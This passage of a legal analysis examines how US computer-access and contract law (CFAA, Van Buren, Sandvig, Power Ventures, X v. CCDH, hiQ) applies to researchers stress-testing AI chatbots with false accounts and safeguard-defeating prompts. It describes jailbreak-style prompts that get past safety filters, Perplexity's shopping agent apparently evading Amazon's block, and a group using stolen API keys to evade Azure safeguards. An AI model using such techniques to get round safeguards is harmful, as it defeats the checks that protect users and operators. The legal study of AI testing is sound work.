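A court might also be less willing to regard a chatbot as a public forum, because a conversation with ChatGPT is normally visible only to the customer and the company, whereas people use LinkedIn to speak to one another. The argument about harmless lies applies more easily to chatbots, especially if the testers pay the normal price and want the answers only for research.

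### The 2020 ruling

By the second ruling, Mislove and Wilson had named LinkedIn, Monster, Glassdoor and Entelo as sites they planned to test. Wilson had secured funding and approval from a research ethics board. After a hearing in November 2019, Bates asked both sides to explain exactly what the researchers would do and what the statute's key terms meant.

On March 27, 2020, in *Sandvig v. Barr*, Bates of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia concluded that merely breaking a consumer website's terms is not a crime under either phrase of the access provision. The ruling excluded the fictitious accounts that he had read the statute to cover two years earlier. He gave three main grounds.

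People should be able to find out what the criminal law forbids, but terms of service give poor notice because they are long and dense, they change, and some sites put them behind a link at the bottom of the page. This is a good reason not to prosecute ordinary users, but a weaker one for researchers who study the terms before they start. Mislove and Wilson admitted that they would knowingly break the rules, which was partly why, in 2018, Bates rejected their claim that the statute was too vague. Still, the access provision has to mean the same thing for every user, including those who never read the terms.

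The ruling rests on more than concerns about notice. The government argued that even a single condition announced on a site's home page could limit authorization. Such a condition would give visitors fair warning, but Bates held that contractual restrictions of this kind were still not enough to limit authorization.

Bates warned that the government's reading of the CFAA would let private companies write criminal law, turning "each webmaster into his own legislature". This had troubled him less in 2018, when he compared the CFAA to trespass law, which lets homeowners decide who may enter without making them lawmakers. In 2020 he still did not call the problem a standard case of unconstitutional delegation, but he thought it serious enough to favor the narrower reading.

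*Another Court Significantly Limits the Scope of Criminal CFAA*, on Eric Goldman's blog, objects that a password also lets a private company set the boundaries of a crime. That is true, but a password controls only who gets in, while terms can regulate anything a customer does afterwards, including what the customer asks and publishes. OpenAI, for example, bans "unsolicited safety testing." If breaking its terms were a crime, OpenAI could have outsiders prosecuted for testing its product for dangers, and could change the definition of the offense whenever it revised its policy. For AI testing, this ground is the strongest of the three.

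The statute's text and history did not settle whether breaking a website's terms of service could be a crime, so Judge Bates followed two principles and chose the narrower reading. Under the rule of lenity, courts resolve real ambiguity in a criminal law in the defendant's favor. They also prefer a reading that avoids a serious constitutional question.

This ground works only if the judge finds the statute ambiguous. Bates conceded that his interpretation might not be the only reasonable one. Federal appeals courts had disagreed for years about employees who used an employer's computer for forbidden purposes, and he did not take a side. But most courts that had considered consumer websites agreed with him. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, had held that breaking a website's terms "without more" could not establish liability under the CFAA. A federal court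 in Illinois had reached the same result in a case about a fake social media account.

### Sign-up pages and passwords

Instead of the terms of service, Bates used what he called an authentication gate as the boundary of authorized access, an idea he took from the legal scholar Orin Kerr. An authentication gate checks whether a user is the person entitled to the information. A person who bypasses it, for instance by using someone else's password, acts without authorization.

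Job sites had passwords too, but the researchers did not plan to get around them. They would register, pay any fee and use the login details they were given. The password would confirm that the person returning to the account had opened it, even if the name on the account was false. In effect, Bates treated a sign-up page open to everyone as part of the public internet.

In 2018, he had rejected a similar argument by Kerr. He wrote in 2020 that he had changed his approach "upon further reflection" and after seeing more evidence about the sites' terms.

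Wilson had previously used borrowed business information to get into CareerBuilder, another job site. After Judge Bates asked about this, both researchers promised not to supply real-world business credentials, such as license details, in their future tests. Bates therefore did not decide whether using false or borrowed credentials to reach a closed part of a site would break the law.

The same distinction would matter for chatbots that verify identity. CCDH's researchers typed in a false age and ChatGPT accepted it, much as a job site would accept an invented applicant. Using another person's passport to pass an identity check would be far closer to getting through a gate with someone else's credentials.

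More generally, Goldman's blog noted that if a login screen can limit authorization but the terms of service cannot, it is unclear what determines which information a legitimate account holder may obtain after logging in.

### What the researchers won

Bates decided that the researchers' plans were not crimes, so he dismissed the case as moot, meaning that no live dispute remained. The researchers got the interpretation they needed but no order to enforce it. Bates did not decide whether the First Amendment protected the fictitious accounts. His opinion did not bind other judges or prohibit the Justice Department from bringing charges elsewhere on its own reading of the law.

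For this reason the researchers appealed, even though they had won. The ACLU of DC's *Sandvig v. Barr* (2016), a case page updated as the litigation went on, explains that the ruling was "just one judge's opinion" and that no court order protected its clients. PacerMonitor (2020), which tracks court records, shows that the federal appeals court in Washington opened the case on May 28, 2020. By then the Supreme Court had agreed to hear *Van Buren v. United States*, its first case on the CFAA, so the researchers asked the appeals court to wait. They dropped the appeal after the Supreme Court adopted a narrow reading of the statute in June 2021, and the appeals court closed the case on June 10 without ruling on Bates's reasoning.

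Bates also noted that breaking terms could still create civil liability under other federal and state laws. However, the Congressional Research Service's *Cybercrime and the Law* (2023) quotes court decisions requiring judges to interpret the CFAA the same way in criminal and civil cases. If Bates was right about what the CFAA's access provision means, a company should not be able to win a civil claim under it by proving only that a tester broke the terms.

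The most important question left open for testers is whether a cease-and-desist letter, in which a company tells someone to stop, can withdraw that person's permission to use a site that is open to everyone else. Bates declined to decide this in a footnote, and no website had sent the researchers such a letter. A writer on Goldman's blog concluded that criminal liability might begin with the first letter, and would not have volunteered for the research team without the websites' cooperation.

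### The worked example after Sandvig

Like the job sites' restricted pages, the chatbot in the worked example is available to anyone who opens an account. On Bates's reasoning, the university team would not commit a crime merely by stating invented political views or having each researcher run several accounts, because the company would have issued each login to the person using it.

The script that sends the prompts should also be safe from prosecution under the access provision. Bates's 2018 discussion of bots closely fits such a script, because a researcher could type the same questions by hand. Using a script in the app would still break the contracts described earlier.

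The legal status of the batch of forbidden prompts is less certain, because Bates was not considering a system that writes new text for each request. A chatbot's safety filter generally checks the content of a request, not the customer's identity. Under the 2020 test, it is therefore not an authentication gate, and persuading the chatbot to produce political misinformation would not be a crime under the access provision just because the policy forbids it. A prompt that exposed another customer's conversations would be different, because that customer's password protects them.

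Opening new accounts after the suspensions carries the greatest risk. A suspension is notice to a particular user to stay out, much like a cease-and-desist letter, and the Ninth Circuit has held that a person can violate the CFAA by accessing a computer after its owner has explicitly revoked permission. The team could argue that it had used the public sign-up page again and bypassed nothing, but *Sandvig* doesn't clearly protect it at that point. A cautious team would therefore stop using the service until it had legal advice or the company's consent.

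## Computer access law after Van Buren

Fourteen months after the second *Sandvig* ruling, the Supreme Court rejected the Justice Department's broad reading of the CFAA in *Van Buren*. Unlike *Sandvig*, the decision binds every American court, and it makes prosecution for an ordinary chatbot test unlikely. Testers still run a risk if they go back to a service after the company has withdrawn permission, and a court might treat a prompt that defeats a safeguard as a kind of break-in.

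### A license-plate search in Georgia

The Supreme Court's *Van Buren v. United States* (2021) concerned a police sergeant's database search, not research. The sergeant, Nathan Van Buren, had asked an acquaintance for a loan. The man recorded him and complained to the sheriff's office, and the FBI arranged a sting. Van Buren agreed to look up a license plate in a state police database for about $5,000. He ran the search from his patrol car with his own valid login, knowing that his department allowed such searches only for police work. A jury convicted him under the CFAA, and the trial court sentenced him to 18 months in prison.

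Both sides agreed that Van Buren had permission to use the database, but they disagreed about whether he was "entitled so to obtain" the record, in the words of the statute. Justice Amy Coney Barrett, writing for six of the nine justices, relied heavily on the word "so". She read it as referring to the only method the definition mentions, which is using a computer that the person is allowed to access. Under this reading, an employee violates the CFAA by opening a folder that is off limits, but not by opening a permitted folder for a forbidden reason.

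The government argued that "so" covered any explicit limit, including one in a private agreement. Barrett pointed out that, under this reading, an employee could lawfully open a file in the morning to prepare for a meeting but commit a crime by opening it again in the afternoon to write a resume to send to a competitor.

Justice Barrett called her test a "gates-up-or-down inquiry", meaning that a person either can or cannot enter a computer system or a particular area within it. It applies both to outsiders who break in and to insiders who enter areas that are off-limits to them. Van Buren's motive was corrupt, but he was allowed to access the information he obtained, so he had not violated the CFAA.

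*Van Buren* helps testers because most restrictions in a usage policy concern purpose or behavior. A customer who asks a chatbot about abortion to test whether it answers Republicans and Democrats differently accesses the same part of the service as a customer who is curious about abortion. After *Van Buren*, the reason for asking cannot alone make the question a federal crime.

### The footnote on contracts

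The Supreme Court decided a narrower question in *Van Buren* than Judge Bates had in *Sandvig*. Bates held that a consumer website's terms of service do not set the limits of authorization. The Court held only that a person with access to information may obtain it for an improper purpose. In footnote 8, which Lawfare reproduces, the Court declined to decide whether a barrier to access must be technological or could also come from "limits contained in contracts or policies".

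The footnote puzzled Lawfare's commentator because the case seemed to be about whether a policy mattered. One way to reconcile the footnote with the rest of the case is to separate rules about entry from rules about use. A policy against personal searches regulates how someone uses a database, while a policy that bars a contractor from ever opening the payroll folder regulates entry, even though no password protects the folder. The footnote leaves room for a court to enforce the payroll rule through the CFAA.

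Project DISCO's *So, the Supreme Court Preserves Security Research from the CFAA* reads the footnote as possibly distinguishing insiders from outsiders. Insiders, who have agreed to a contract, might be subject to its limits, while outsiders would be liable only for crossing a technological barrier. This distinction would be bad for chatbot testers, because anyone who opens an account has accepted a contract. An AI company could try to exploit it by rewording its terms from "do not use the service for safety testing" to "you may not access the service for safety testing".

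EFF argues that such rewording should not work. In *Van Buren*, the government similarly distinguished a ban on using a database for a forbidden purpose from a ban on using its information for that purpose. The Court refused to treat the ban on using the database as a criminally enforceable limit on access. EFF has the stronger argument for consumer services, because the justices also worried about criminalizing commonplace computer use. But the Supreme Court left the question open, so a later court would have to decide it.

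### Access after a company says no

A cease-and-desist letter creates a more immediate risk than the footnote. The leading case is the Ninth Circuit's *Facebook, Inc. v. Steven Vachani* (2016), usually called *Power Ventures* after the company Vachani ran. Power let people manage several social networks in one place. It invited users to promote the service through their Facebook accounts, and those who clicked "Yes, I do!" arguably gave Power permission to access Facebook.

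Facebook sent Power a cease-and-desist letter on December 1, 2008, and blocked its internet address, but Power carried on. The Ninth Circuit held that Power violated the CFAA, but only by continuing after it received the letter. The two Ninth Circuit rules mentioned earlier, quoted in Fenwick's *Accessing a Website After Receiving a Cease and Desist Letter*, come from this decision. Breaking a website's terms does not by itself violate the CFAA, but returning after permission has been explicitly revoked can. The judges added that using technological tricks or a third party's help does not excuse someone who returns.

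*Power Ventures* predates *Van Buren* and does not fit easily with it, because a cease-and-desist letter does not technically block access, and someone who ignores one may still be able to sign up. In *hiQ Labs v. LinkedIn* (2022), the Ninth Circuit held that copying publicly available data is not access "without authorization", but that case concerned pages that anyone could read without logging in. Most testing of hosted chatbots happens inside accounts, as Power's activity did, so a tester in the western states should assume that *Power Ventures* still applies.

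### Amazon v. Perplexity

Amazon tried to extend *Power Ventures* to AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks for a user. Perplexity, an AI search company, makes a web browser, Comet, whose optional agent, the Assistant, can shop on Amazon from inside a customer's account. Amazon told Perplexity it did not allow this. According to the complaint described in PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace*, Amazon put up a technical barrier on August 19, 2025, and within 24 hours Perplexity released a version of Comet that evaded it.

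Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025. On March 9, 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney ordered Perplexity to keep its agents off Amazon's site while the case continued. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) explains that she relied on *Power Ventures* and found "strong evidence" that Perplexity had continued to access the site after a cease-and-desist letter, with customers' consent but without Amazon's authorization.

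The Ninth Circuit suspended that order during the appeal and threw it out on August 4, 2026. As Rijo (2026) describes in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*, the result depended on who had accessed Amazon's computers. The Assistant takes screenshots of the customer's browser, sends them to Perplexity and receives instructions. Only the customer's browser communicates with Amazon. The judges therefore concluded that the customer was accessing Amazon, using the Assistant as a tool. They rejected Amazon's claim under California's computer crime statute for the same reason.

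Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) explains how the judges in Perplexity's case distinguished *Power Ventures*. The *Power Ventures* court had assumed that Power itself entered Facebook's servers, and focused on whether Power had permission. The judges in Perplexity's case did not reach the question of permission, so they left the rule about revocation intact.

On August 18, Amazon asked for a rehearing, arguing that the judges had refused to apply an earlier Ninth Circuit decision (MLex, 2026). The court rejected Amazon's latest bid on September 10 and left the August ruling in place, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). Amazon returned to the trial court with an amended complaint on September 21. Constantin (2026) reported in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* that the new complaint relied on contract law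 instead of hacking law and accused Perplexity of misleading the appeals court. The August ruling depended on how Comet works, so different evidence on that point could revive the CFAA claim.

Perplexity's victory helps testers much less than it helps companies that build agents. A researcher who opens an account and runs a script from a university computer is the user, and under the Ninth Circuit's reasoning, the user is the one who accesses the service. That would still be true if the researcher used another company's agent. In comments published with McCarthy (2026), *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, the law professor Eric Goldman asked whether Amazon could now sue Perplexity's users instead.

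The judges read the statute narrowly partly because Amazon's theory could expose people to criminal liability for using an AI browser. But they noted that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service, which leaves contract claims available.

### Prompts that defeat a safeguard

Before *Van Buren*, Evtimov, O'Hair and colleagues asked in *Is Tricking a Robot Hacking?* (2019) how the CFAA applies to someone who fools a machine-learning system without breaking into it, for example by making a car's software misread a stop sign. They worried that a broad reading of the statute could deter research, while a narrow one could let real attackers escape liability and give companies less reason to secure their systems. Kumar, Albert and Penney asked the same question about language models in *Ignore Safety Directions. Violate the CFAA?* (2024).

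*Van Buren* left doubt about limits that exist only in a contract, but a company that wanted to treat such a prompt as unauthorized access could argue that a filter is part of the system itself. Under this argument, the filter lowers a gate in front of certain outputs, and the tester forced it open. It would not matter that the filter failed, because getting past a weak barrier is still unauthorized access.

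A tester could reply that the prompt did not give them access to any new part of the system. The company lets every customer send text to the model, and the tester did only that. *Van Buren* defines access as entering a system or a part of it, such as a file, folder or database. The model generates a dangerous answer in response to the request, using the same system that generates harmless answers, rather than retrieving it from a restricted folder. On this view, the safeguard limits what an authorized customer can get the service to do, and defeating it is a permitted use that produces a result the company does not want.

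The tester has the better argument when a prompt produces only new text in the tester's own conversation. That argument follows the Court's definition of access more closely, and the company's position would lead to odd results. Two customers could ask the same question, and only the one whose wording got past the filter would have entered a forbidden area. What counts as a crime would also change whenever the company adjusted the filter. If the statute is ambiguous, the rule of lenity favors the tester too.

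The argument is weaker when the prompt retrieves existing information. Another customer's conversation is again the clearest case. A model connected to a company's files might also open a document that the customer has no right to see, and making the request in plain English would hardly protect the customer from liability. A company's hidden instructions to its chatbot are harder to classify, because the company stores them and means to keep them private, but the model processes them in every customer's conversation.

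A separate part of the CFAA covers people who intentionally damage a computer without authorization by sending it information or commands. The statute defines damage as impairment to the integrity or availability of data, a program, a system or information. A prompt that produces an unwanted answer in one conversation leaves the service working as before for everyone else, but one that corrupted stored data or took the service offline would meet that definition, whatever the sender hoped to learn.

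### What a company must prove to sue

A company can sue under the CFAA without a prosecutor. To win a civil claim based on the access provision, it must prove a violation of that provision and, usually, a loss of at least $5,000 within a year. It can then seek money or an injunction, a court order to stop.

Parties often dispute what counts as a loss. The statute includes the reasonable costs of responding to an offense, assessing damage and restoring systems, along with revenue lost because of an interruption in service. In *Power Ventures*, Facebook met the threshold with staff time. Mintz's *Facebook v. Vachani* (2016) notes that Facebook employees had spent hours worth more than $5,000 responding to Power. At $100 an hour, 50 hours of work would reach that figure.

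*Van Buren* gave defendants a better argument for limiting what plaintiffs can count as loss. Barrett observed that the statute's definitions of damage and loss focus on "technological harms", such as corrupted files. She made the point to support her reading of "exceeds authorized access", and the Court did not have to decide what a civil plaintiff can count, but lower courts have used it to limit claims. In 2024, a federal judge in San Francisco dismissed a CFAA claim by X, the social network, against CCDH, the group that later tested ChatGPT with teenage personas. X had counted as loss what it spent investigating how CCDH got access to its data, and the judge held that such costs were not technological harm.

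That reading is not settled, but it would defeat most claims over chatbot testing, because a few thousand questions rarely damage anything. Amazon persuaded the trial court that it had met the threshold in its case against Perplexity, and ZwillGen's *Web Scraping Digest* (2026) notes that the appeals court did not review that point. A company that spends a week tracing linked accounts could still cite *Power Ventures*, and the tester would have to pay a lawyer to answer the claim.

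### The Justice Department's charging policy

Federal prosecutors follow a policy that the Department of Justice adopted in May 2022 and published in the *Computer Fraud and Abuse Act* chapter of its manual for prosecutors. The policy's rules on terms of service are more useful to most chatbot testers than its better-known promise to security researchers.

The department will not charge someone with exceeding authorized access solely for breaking the terms of a web service available to the general public. This includes services that let people register, free or for a fee, "without human intervention", as most chatbot services do. The department's examples of conduct that may break a contract but does not end a user's authorization include "creating fictional accounts on hiring, housing, or rental websites", which is almost exactly what the *Sandvig* researchers had planned to do.

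The policy also partly addresses the question left open by footnote 8. Prosecutors may charge someone with exceeding authorized access only if code or configuration divides the computer into areas, such as files, folders, user accounts or databases. Contracts and terms of service do not create such a division, but the department keeps a narrow exception for agreements that completely prohibit a person from opening particular files, databases, folders or accounts.

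A safety filter does not obviously divide a chatbot into areas of that kind, so the policy also favors the tester on adversarial prompts. It does give some support to the case against the tester. The department explains that a barrier need not be impenetrable, and that even one that fails can help prove that a defendant knew the access was unauthorized. But besides proving knowledge, prosecutors would still have to identify an area that the tester had no right to enter.

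Under the department's separate promise on research, prosecutors "should decline" a case if the evidence shows that the defendant's conduct was, and was intended to be, good-faith security research. The department's definition, given earlier, covers only work on security flaws and excludes people who look for them to extort the owners.

In April 2024 HackerOne, a company that connects organizations with outside security testers, asked the department to make clear that this protection covers good-faith testing of AI. The policy's wording mattered because much AI testing looks for flaws other than security flaws. The department did not add AI to the policy, although it supported AI research in a copyright proceeding that spring. A copy of the manual from May 2026 still contains the 2022 definition, and its last listed update is May 2022.

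The omission does not matter for a tester who merely breaks terms of service, because the department has already ruled out that kind of case. The research promise matters when access is unauthorized. The department will treat a person as unauthorized after an owner expressly revokes permission, for example through an unambiguous written cease-and-desist message that the person receives and understands. Someone who continued testing a chatbot for bias after that would need the research promise, but its definition fits that work poorly.

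The policy appears to remain in force in late 2026. The Department of Justice has moved the press release announcing it to an archive site, but that did not remove the policy from the manual. Prosecutors must consult the department's computer crime specialists before bringing charges under the CFAA. If those specialists advise against a charge of exceeding authorized access, prosecutors need approval from the deputy attorney general's staff to bring it.

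The department states that nobody can enforce the policy against the government in court, so a defendant cannot use it to have a case dismissed. The department could also withdraw the policy at any time. Federal prosecutors generally have five years to bring charges, so a new policy could affect tests that people have already run. A company can still sue over a test that the department would never prosecute. Jenner & Block's *DOJ Revises CFAA Charging Policy to Provide Clarity for Cybersecurity Research* notes that the policy does not affect state criminal laws or civil claims under the CFAA.

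### The worked example before and after suspension

The university team's 4,000 prompts are fairly safe under the CFAA as long as the company has not told the team to stop. All 40 accounts had access to the service, and the team used each one as the account holder. The team's purpose is irrelevant after *Van Buren*. The Justice Department's policy rules out a charge of exceeding authorized access based only on a violation of the company's terms, even if some of the registration details were false.

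The batch of requests for political misinformation carries slightly more risk because the argument over safeguards is unsettled, even if the team receives only newly written text. The team should use separate accounts for that batch and the harmless questions, so that a suspension over one does not interrupt the other.

A suspension changes the team's legal position from that moment, but it does not make the earlier prompts unauthorized, so the team can still analyze and publish the answers it already has without creating new liability under the CFAA. Whether the team may continue testing depends partly on what the company wrote. An automated notice that one account has broken a rule might withdraw permission only for that account. A written demand that the university stop all testing would clearly withdraw permission for every account, including those that still work.

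Opening new accounts after such a letter would closely resemble what Power did. A court following *Power Ventures* might treat signing up again through the public page as the technological trickery that the Ninth Circuit refused to excuse. The company would still have to prove $5,000 in losses, but the cost of the staff time spent linking the new accounts to the old ones might be enough. The department's promise about research would probably not protect this kind of test from prosecution.

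## Lawsuits over contract breach and other civil claims

A test can be legal under the CFAA and still break a contract. A company that sues for breach can point to the tester's agreement to the terms and to the published report, which usually explains how the tester broke them. The company will have more trouble showing that the breach caused it any loss.

### What a company has to prove

OpenAI and Anthropic both choose California law in their US consumer terms. To win a claim for breach of contract under that law, the company must show that a contract existed, that it did what the contract required of it or had an excuse for not doing so, that the customer broke the contract, and that the breach harmed the company.

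Courts generally enforce terms that a customer accepts by clicking a button beside a clear notice, even if the customer never reads them. Registering under an invented name does not undo the agreement. A breach can be as easy to prove as the agreement itself, because good researchers describe their methods.

Damages are harder to prove. Contract law tries to put the company in the position it would have been in if the customer had kept the contract. If a tester pays $20 a month for each of 40 accounts, the company collects $800 a month, and producing a few thousand answers costs it little. If the tester had obeyed the terms by not running the test, the company would not have received that money.

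A company can also claim special damages, which are losses that arise from the particular circumstances of the contract or the parties. It can recover them only if the customer knew or should have known about those circumstances when agreeing to the contract. The classic example is *Hadley v. Baxendale*, an English case from 1854. A carrier took a week to deliver a mill's broken crankshaft to the builder who needed it as a model for a new one. The mill's owner could not recover the profits lost during the delay because he had not told the carrier that the mill could not run without the shaft.

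A company with no provable loss might ask for nominal damages, often a dollar, or for an injunction. To get an injunction, it has to persuade the judge that it faces harm that money cannot repair. An injunction may be more useful to the company than damages, because a tester who disobeys it is in contempt of court.

### Clauses that change the stakes

A company can avoid having to prove damages by fixing them in advance. Since November 2024, X's terms have set damages of $15,000 per million posts for anyone who views or collects more than a million in 24 hours. An AI company could similarly set damages for each automated prompt. In consumer contracts, however, California allows such clauses only where the actual loss would be impracticable or extremely difficult to calculate. The company would have to defend its figure as an estimate of loss and not a penalty.

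In the United States, each side normally pays its own lawyers, so even a tester who wins can face large legal bills. A contract can instead require the loser to pay both sides' lawyers. If a contract lets only the company recover its legal fees, California applies that clause to both parties, so the company risks having to pay the tester's lawyers if it loses.

Arbitration sends a dispute to a private decision-maker instead of a court. OpenAI's US consumer terms have required it for most disputes since 2023, though new customers can opt out for a short period. Arbitration may be cheaper than a lawsuit, but it rarely produces a public ruling that other testers can rely on. OpenAI's terms have also let either side go to court for an order to stop "unauthorized use or abuse" of the service, the order a company would most likely want against a tester. Anthropic's consumer terms send disputes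 to the courts in San Francisco.

### X Corp. v. Center for Countering Digital Hate

The most useful precedent for testers is the suit that X, formerly Twitter, brought against CCDH. CCDH had collected data on the network in two ways. For *Toxic Twitter*, a February 2023 report, its researchers used SNScrape, a program that gathers posts through the site's search function. They collected posts from ten banned accounts that Elon Musk had reinstated after buying the company, and estimated that the ten would bring in up to $19 million a year in advertising revenue.

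Other CCDH publications used Brandwatch, a company that licensed X's data and sold tools for analyzing it. CCDH was not a Brandwatch customer. X alleged that CCDH logged in with credentials borrowed from the European Climate Foundation, which was a customer.

X sued in July 2023. It accused CCDH's American arm of breaking the terms of service, which banned scraping (copying data from a website with software). X also brought three claims over the borrowed login. One was the CFAA claim described earlier, and the other two were that CCDH had interfered with X's contract with Brandwatch and that it had induced Brandwatch to break it. X asked for at least tens of millions of dollars for advertising revenue it said it lost when companies read CCDH's reports and paused their spending.

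On March 25, 2024, Judge Charles Breyer (2024), in *X Corp v. Center for Countering Digital Hate, Inc., et al*, threw out all of X's claims against the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH). For the state law claims, he used California's anti-SLAPP statute, which targets "strategic lawsuits against public participation", or suits meant to silence critics. The defendant must first show that a claim arises from speech, or activity that furthers speech, on a public issue. The plaintiff must then show a reasonable probability of winning, or the judge strikes the claim.

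X argued that its case was about taking data, not speech. Breyer answered that collecting data for a report is newsgathering, which the statute protects along with the report itself. He left the question of whether CCDH had gathered the data improperly for the second step. X's lawyers also conceded at the hearing that X had alleged no damages that it would have suffered if CCDH had scraped the posts but told nobody about them.

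The contract claim failed because of the damages X sought. The lost advertising did not follow directly from the scraping, so X could recover it only as special damages, which must be foreseeable when the contract is made. CCDH had accepted the terms in 2019, three years before Musk bought the company. Breyer found it implausible that CCDH could have foreseen then that a new owner would bring back banned accounts, that CCDH would report on them, and that advertisers would leave. X replied that its policies had always been subject to change. Breyer wrote that this reasoning would make any policy change foreseeable and the requirement meaningless.

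Breyer also objected that, under state law, courts do not normally award damages for injury to reputation in contract cases, even when a company can put a figure on its lost sales. His procedural objection was that X had not itemized its losses and had given the same lump sum for claims about two different sources of data.

CCDH also made a First Amendment argument. A plaintiff who wants compensation for the effects of a publication may not be able to avoid the strict requirements of defamation law by bringing a different claim. X had not sued for defamation, and Breyer wrote that it "wishes to have it both ways" by seeking damages for harm to its reputation without proving what a defamation claim requires.

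One of the cases he discussed closely resembles an undercover chatbot test. Reporters for ABC used false résumés to get jobs at Food Lion supermarkets and secretly filmed how the stores handled food. In 1999, a federal appeals court refused to let Food Lion recover its losses from the broadcast and left it with $2 in nominal damages. In 1991, the Supreme Court had allowed a source to sue newspapers that promised him confidentiality and then named him, because the broken promise had cost him his job and he was not seeking damages for injury to his reputation. An AI company's complaint about a critical report looks much more like Food Lion's than the source's.

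A chatbot tester would have a weaker foreseeability argument than CCDH had. CCDH opened its account years before the events it reported on, whereas many testers open accounts to write a report and know that a bad result could hurt the company. Anthropic could cite its clause about "reputational harms" to argue that both sides had such losses in mind. The tester would then have to rely more on the general rule against reputation damages and on the First Amendment.

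Breyer did not decide whether CCDH had broken the terms. He also left open an argument in the ACLU's *Brief of Amici Curiae in Support of Defendant* (2023) that enforcing a ban on scraping against researchers would violate California's public policy. That argument could protect more tests than the ruling on damages does, because it would also apply when a company asks only for an injunction.

Breyer refused to let X plead its case again, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Judge dismisses Elon Musk's lawsuit against anti-hate watchdog on free-speech grounds* (2024). X appealed, and Law360's *9th Circ. Judges Doubt X's Claims Against Anti-Hate Group* reports that the Ninth Circuit judges sounded skeptical. One questioned X's claim for contract damages, and another doubted that the defendants could be liable for publishing true information. The court does not appear to have ruled yet. Until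 it does, Breyer's decision is persuasive authority but does not bind other judges.

### hiQ v. LinkedIn

hiQ Labs sold employers analyses of their workers based on public LinkedIn profiles. It is best known for the Ninth Circuit's preliminary ruling in its favor on the CFAA, described earlier. It later lost on contract.

The lawyer Jeffrey Neuburger (2022) reports in *Court Finds hiQ Breached LinkedIn's Terms Prohibiting Scraping* that a trial court ruled that fall that hiQ had broken LinkedIn's user agreement by scraping profiles and using the data. hiQ had also hired contractors to check identities by hand while logged in to LinkedIn, and they opened accounts under false identities when LinkedIn discovered them. hiQ argued that it was not responsible for its contractors, but the judge held that they had acted as its agents when they logged in. A university whose research assistants open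 false accounts on its instructions could expect the same ruling.

hiQ still had a defense to the claim about its own scraping. There was evidence that LinkedIn employees knew about the scraping as early as 2014, and LinkedIn had even let staff attend hiQ's conferences. A jury could have found that LinkedIn had given up its right to enforce the ban. An AI company that has watched researchers test its chatbot for years might face the same argument, although OpenAI's no-waiver clause is meant to block it.

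The parties settled in December 2022, before a jury heard the case, on the terms set out in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Stipulation and [Proposed] Consent Judgment and Permanent Injunction* (2022). hiQ accepted a $500,000 judgment and a permanent ban on using automated tools on LinkedIn without permission, whether logged in or not. It also had to delete its scraping software and the profile data it had collected. For a research team, an order to delete its data could be worse than a fine, because nobody could then check the published results.

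hiQ's concessions are weak evidence of what a court would have decided. By August 2022 it no longer had an ongoing business, so it had little reason to keep fighting, and ZwillGen's *hiQ v. LinkedIn Wrapped Up* (2022) notes that such concessions set no precedent. The finding on false accounts was a real ruling, but the judge did not decide how much money, if any, that breach was worth. hiQ had also let records of its scraping disappear from cloud accounts, and the judge concluded that it should pay a penalty for that. A tester who receives a legal threat should therefore keep every log, including those of failed runs.

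### Facebook and the Ad Observatory

Facebook stopped a research project without filing a lawsuit. Laura Edelson and Damon McCoy of New York University ran the Ad Observatory, which studied political advertising on Facebook. Volunteers installed a browser extension, Ad Observer, that copied the ads Facebook showed them. Two weeks before the 2020 presidential election, Facebook sent the researchers a cease-and-desist letter. The company demanded that they stop using the extension and take down their published results, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Researchers, NYU, Knight Institute Condemn Facebook's Effort to Squelch Independent Research*.

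The two sides negotiated for months. In August 2021, Facebook shut down the researchers' accounts. According to The Independent, the researchers said this happened hours after Edelson told Facebook that they were studying disinformation about the January 6 attack on the US Capitol. Facebook said it was acting against unauthorized scraping to protect users' privacy. The researchers replied that the extension collected nothing outside the frame of the ad.

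Facebook had also suggested that a privacy settlement with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, required it to act. Samuel Levine, the acting head of the agency's consumer protection bureau, told Mark Zuckerberg in *Misleading Claims Regarding FTC Consent Decree* (2021) that this was inaccurate, as the company had by then acknowledged. The settlement allowed Facebook to make exceptions for good-faith research in the public interest, according to a passage of his letter quoted in the Office of Senator Warner's *Letter to Facebook re NYU Ad Observatory* (2021). Levine's letter did not get the accounts restored.

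Facebook never had to prove a breach or any damages. The Ad Observatory could collect ads from volunteers' browsers, but a chatbot tester can't collect any more answers once suspended.

Suing to get an account back is difficult. In the fall of 2026, the Ninth Circuit rejected a Canadian news site's claim that Meta, Facebook's parent company, had broken its contract by canceling the site's account. Law360's *9th Circ. Backs Meta In Publisher's Appeal Over Account Ban* explains that the court relied on Section 230, a statute that protects online services from liability for decisions about publishing other people's material. An AI company could try the same defense, but it fits less well because a company that bans a chatbot tester is not deciding whether to publish the tester's posts. Even without that defense, the terms usually give the company broad power to suspend accounts.

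### Two disputes over AI services

The New York Times sued OpenAI for copyright infringement and filed examples of ChatGPT reproducing its articles almost word for word. In February 2024, OpenAI moved to dismiss parts of the case and alleged that the newspaper "paid someone to hack OpenAI's products". It said the examples had taken tens of thousands of attempts and relied on deceptive prompts that broke its terms of use. The Times answered that it had simply used the product to look for evidence that OpenAI had copied its work.

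In April 2025, Judge Sidney Stein dismissed some secondary claims in the Times's lawsuit against OpenAI but let the main copyright claims go ahead. OpenAI had accused the newspaper of a "hack" to attack its evidence and had not asked for damages over the prompts, so the judge did not need to decide whether the Times had broken the contract or the CFAA.

The complaint about method still matters to testers. If a chatbot gives a bad answer once in 10,000 tries, a report that prints only that answer misleads readers about what customers see. A team can greatly weaken this complaint by publishing all of its prompts and how often they produced bad answers.

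Microsoft brought a very different kind of case in December 2024, in federal court in Virginia. It sued ten unnamed people over alleged misuse of its Azure OpenAI Service, which businesses use to run OpenAI's models. Microsoft alleged that the defendants stole customers' API keys, the secret codes that identify an account to the service. It alleged that they then built software that used the keys to generate images and evade the service's safeguards, and sold access to other people. In February 2025 Microsoft named four defendants, in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam, and said the group's customers had made fake intimate images of celebrities. Its claims included violations of the CFAA, racketeering law and copyright law's ban on circumvention.

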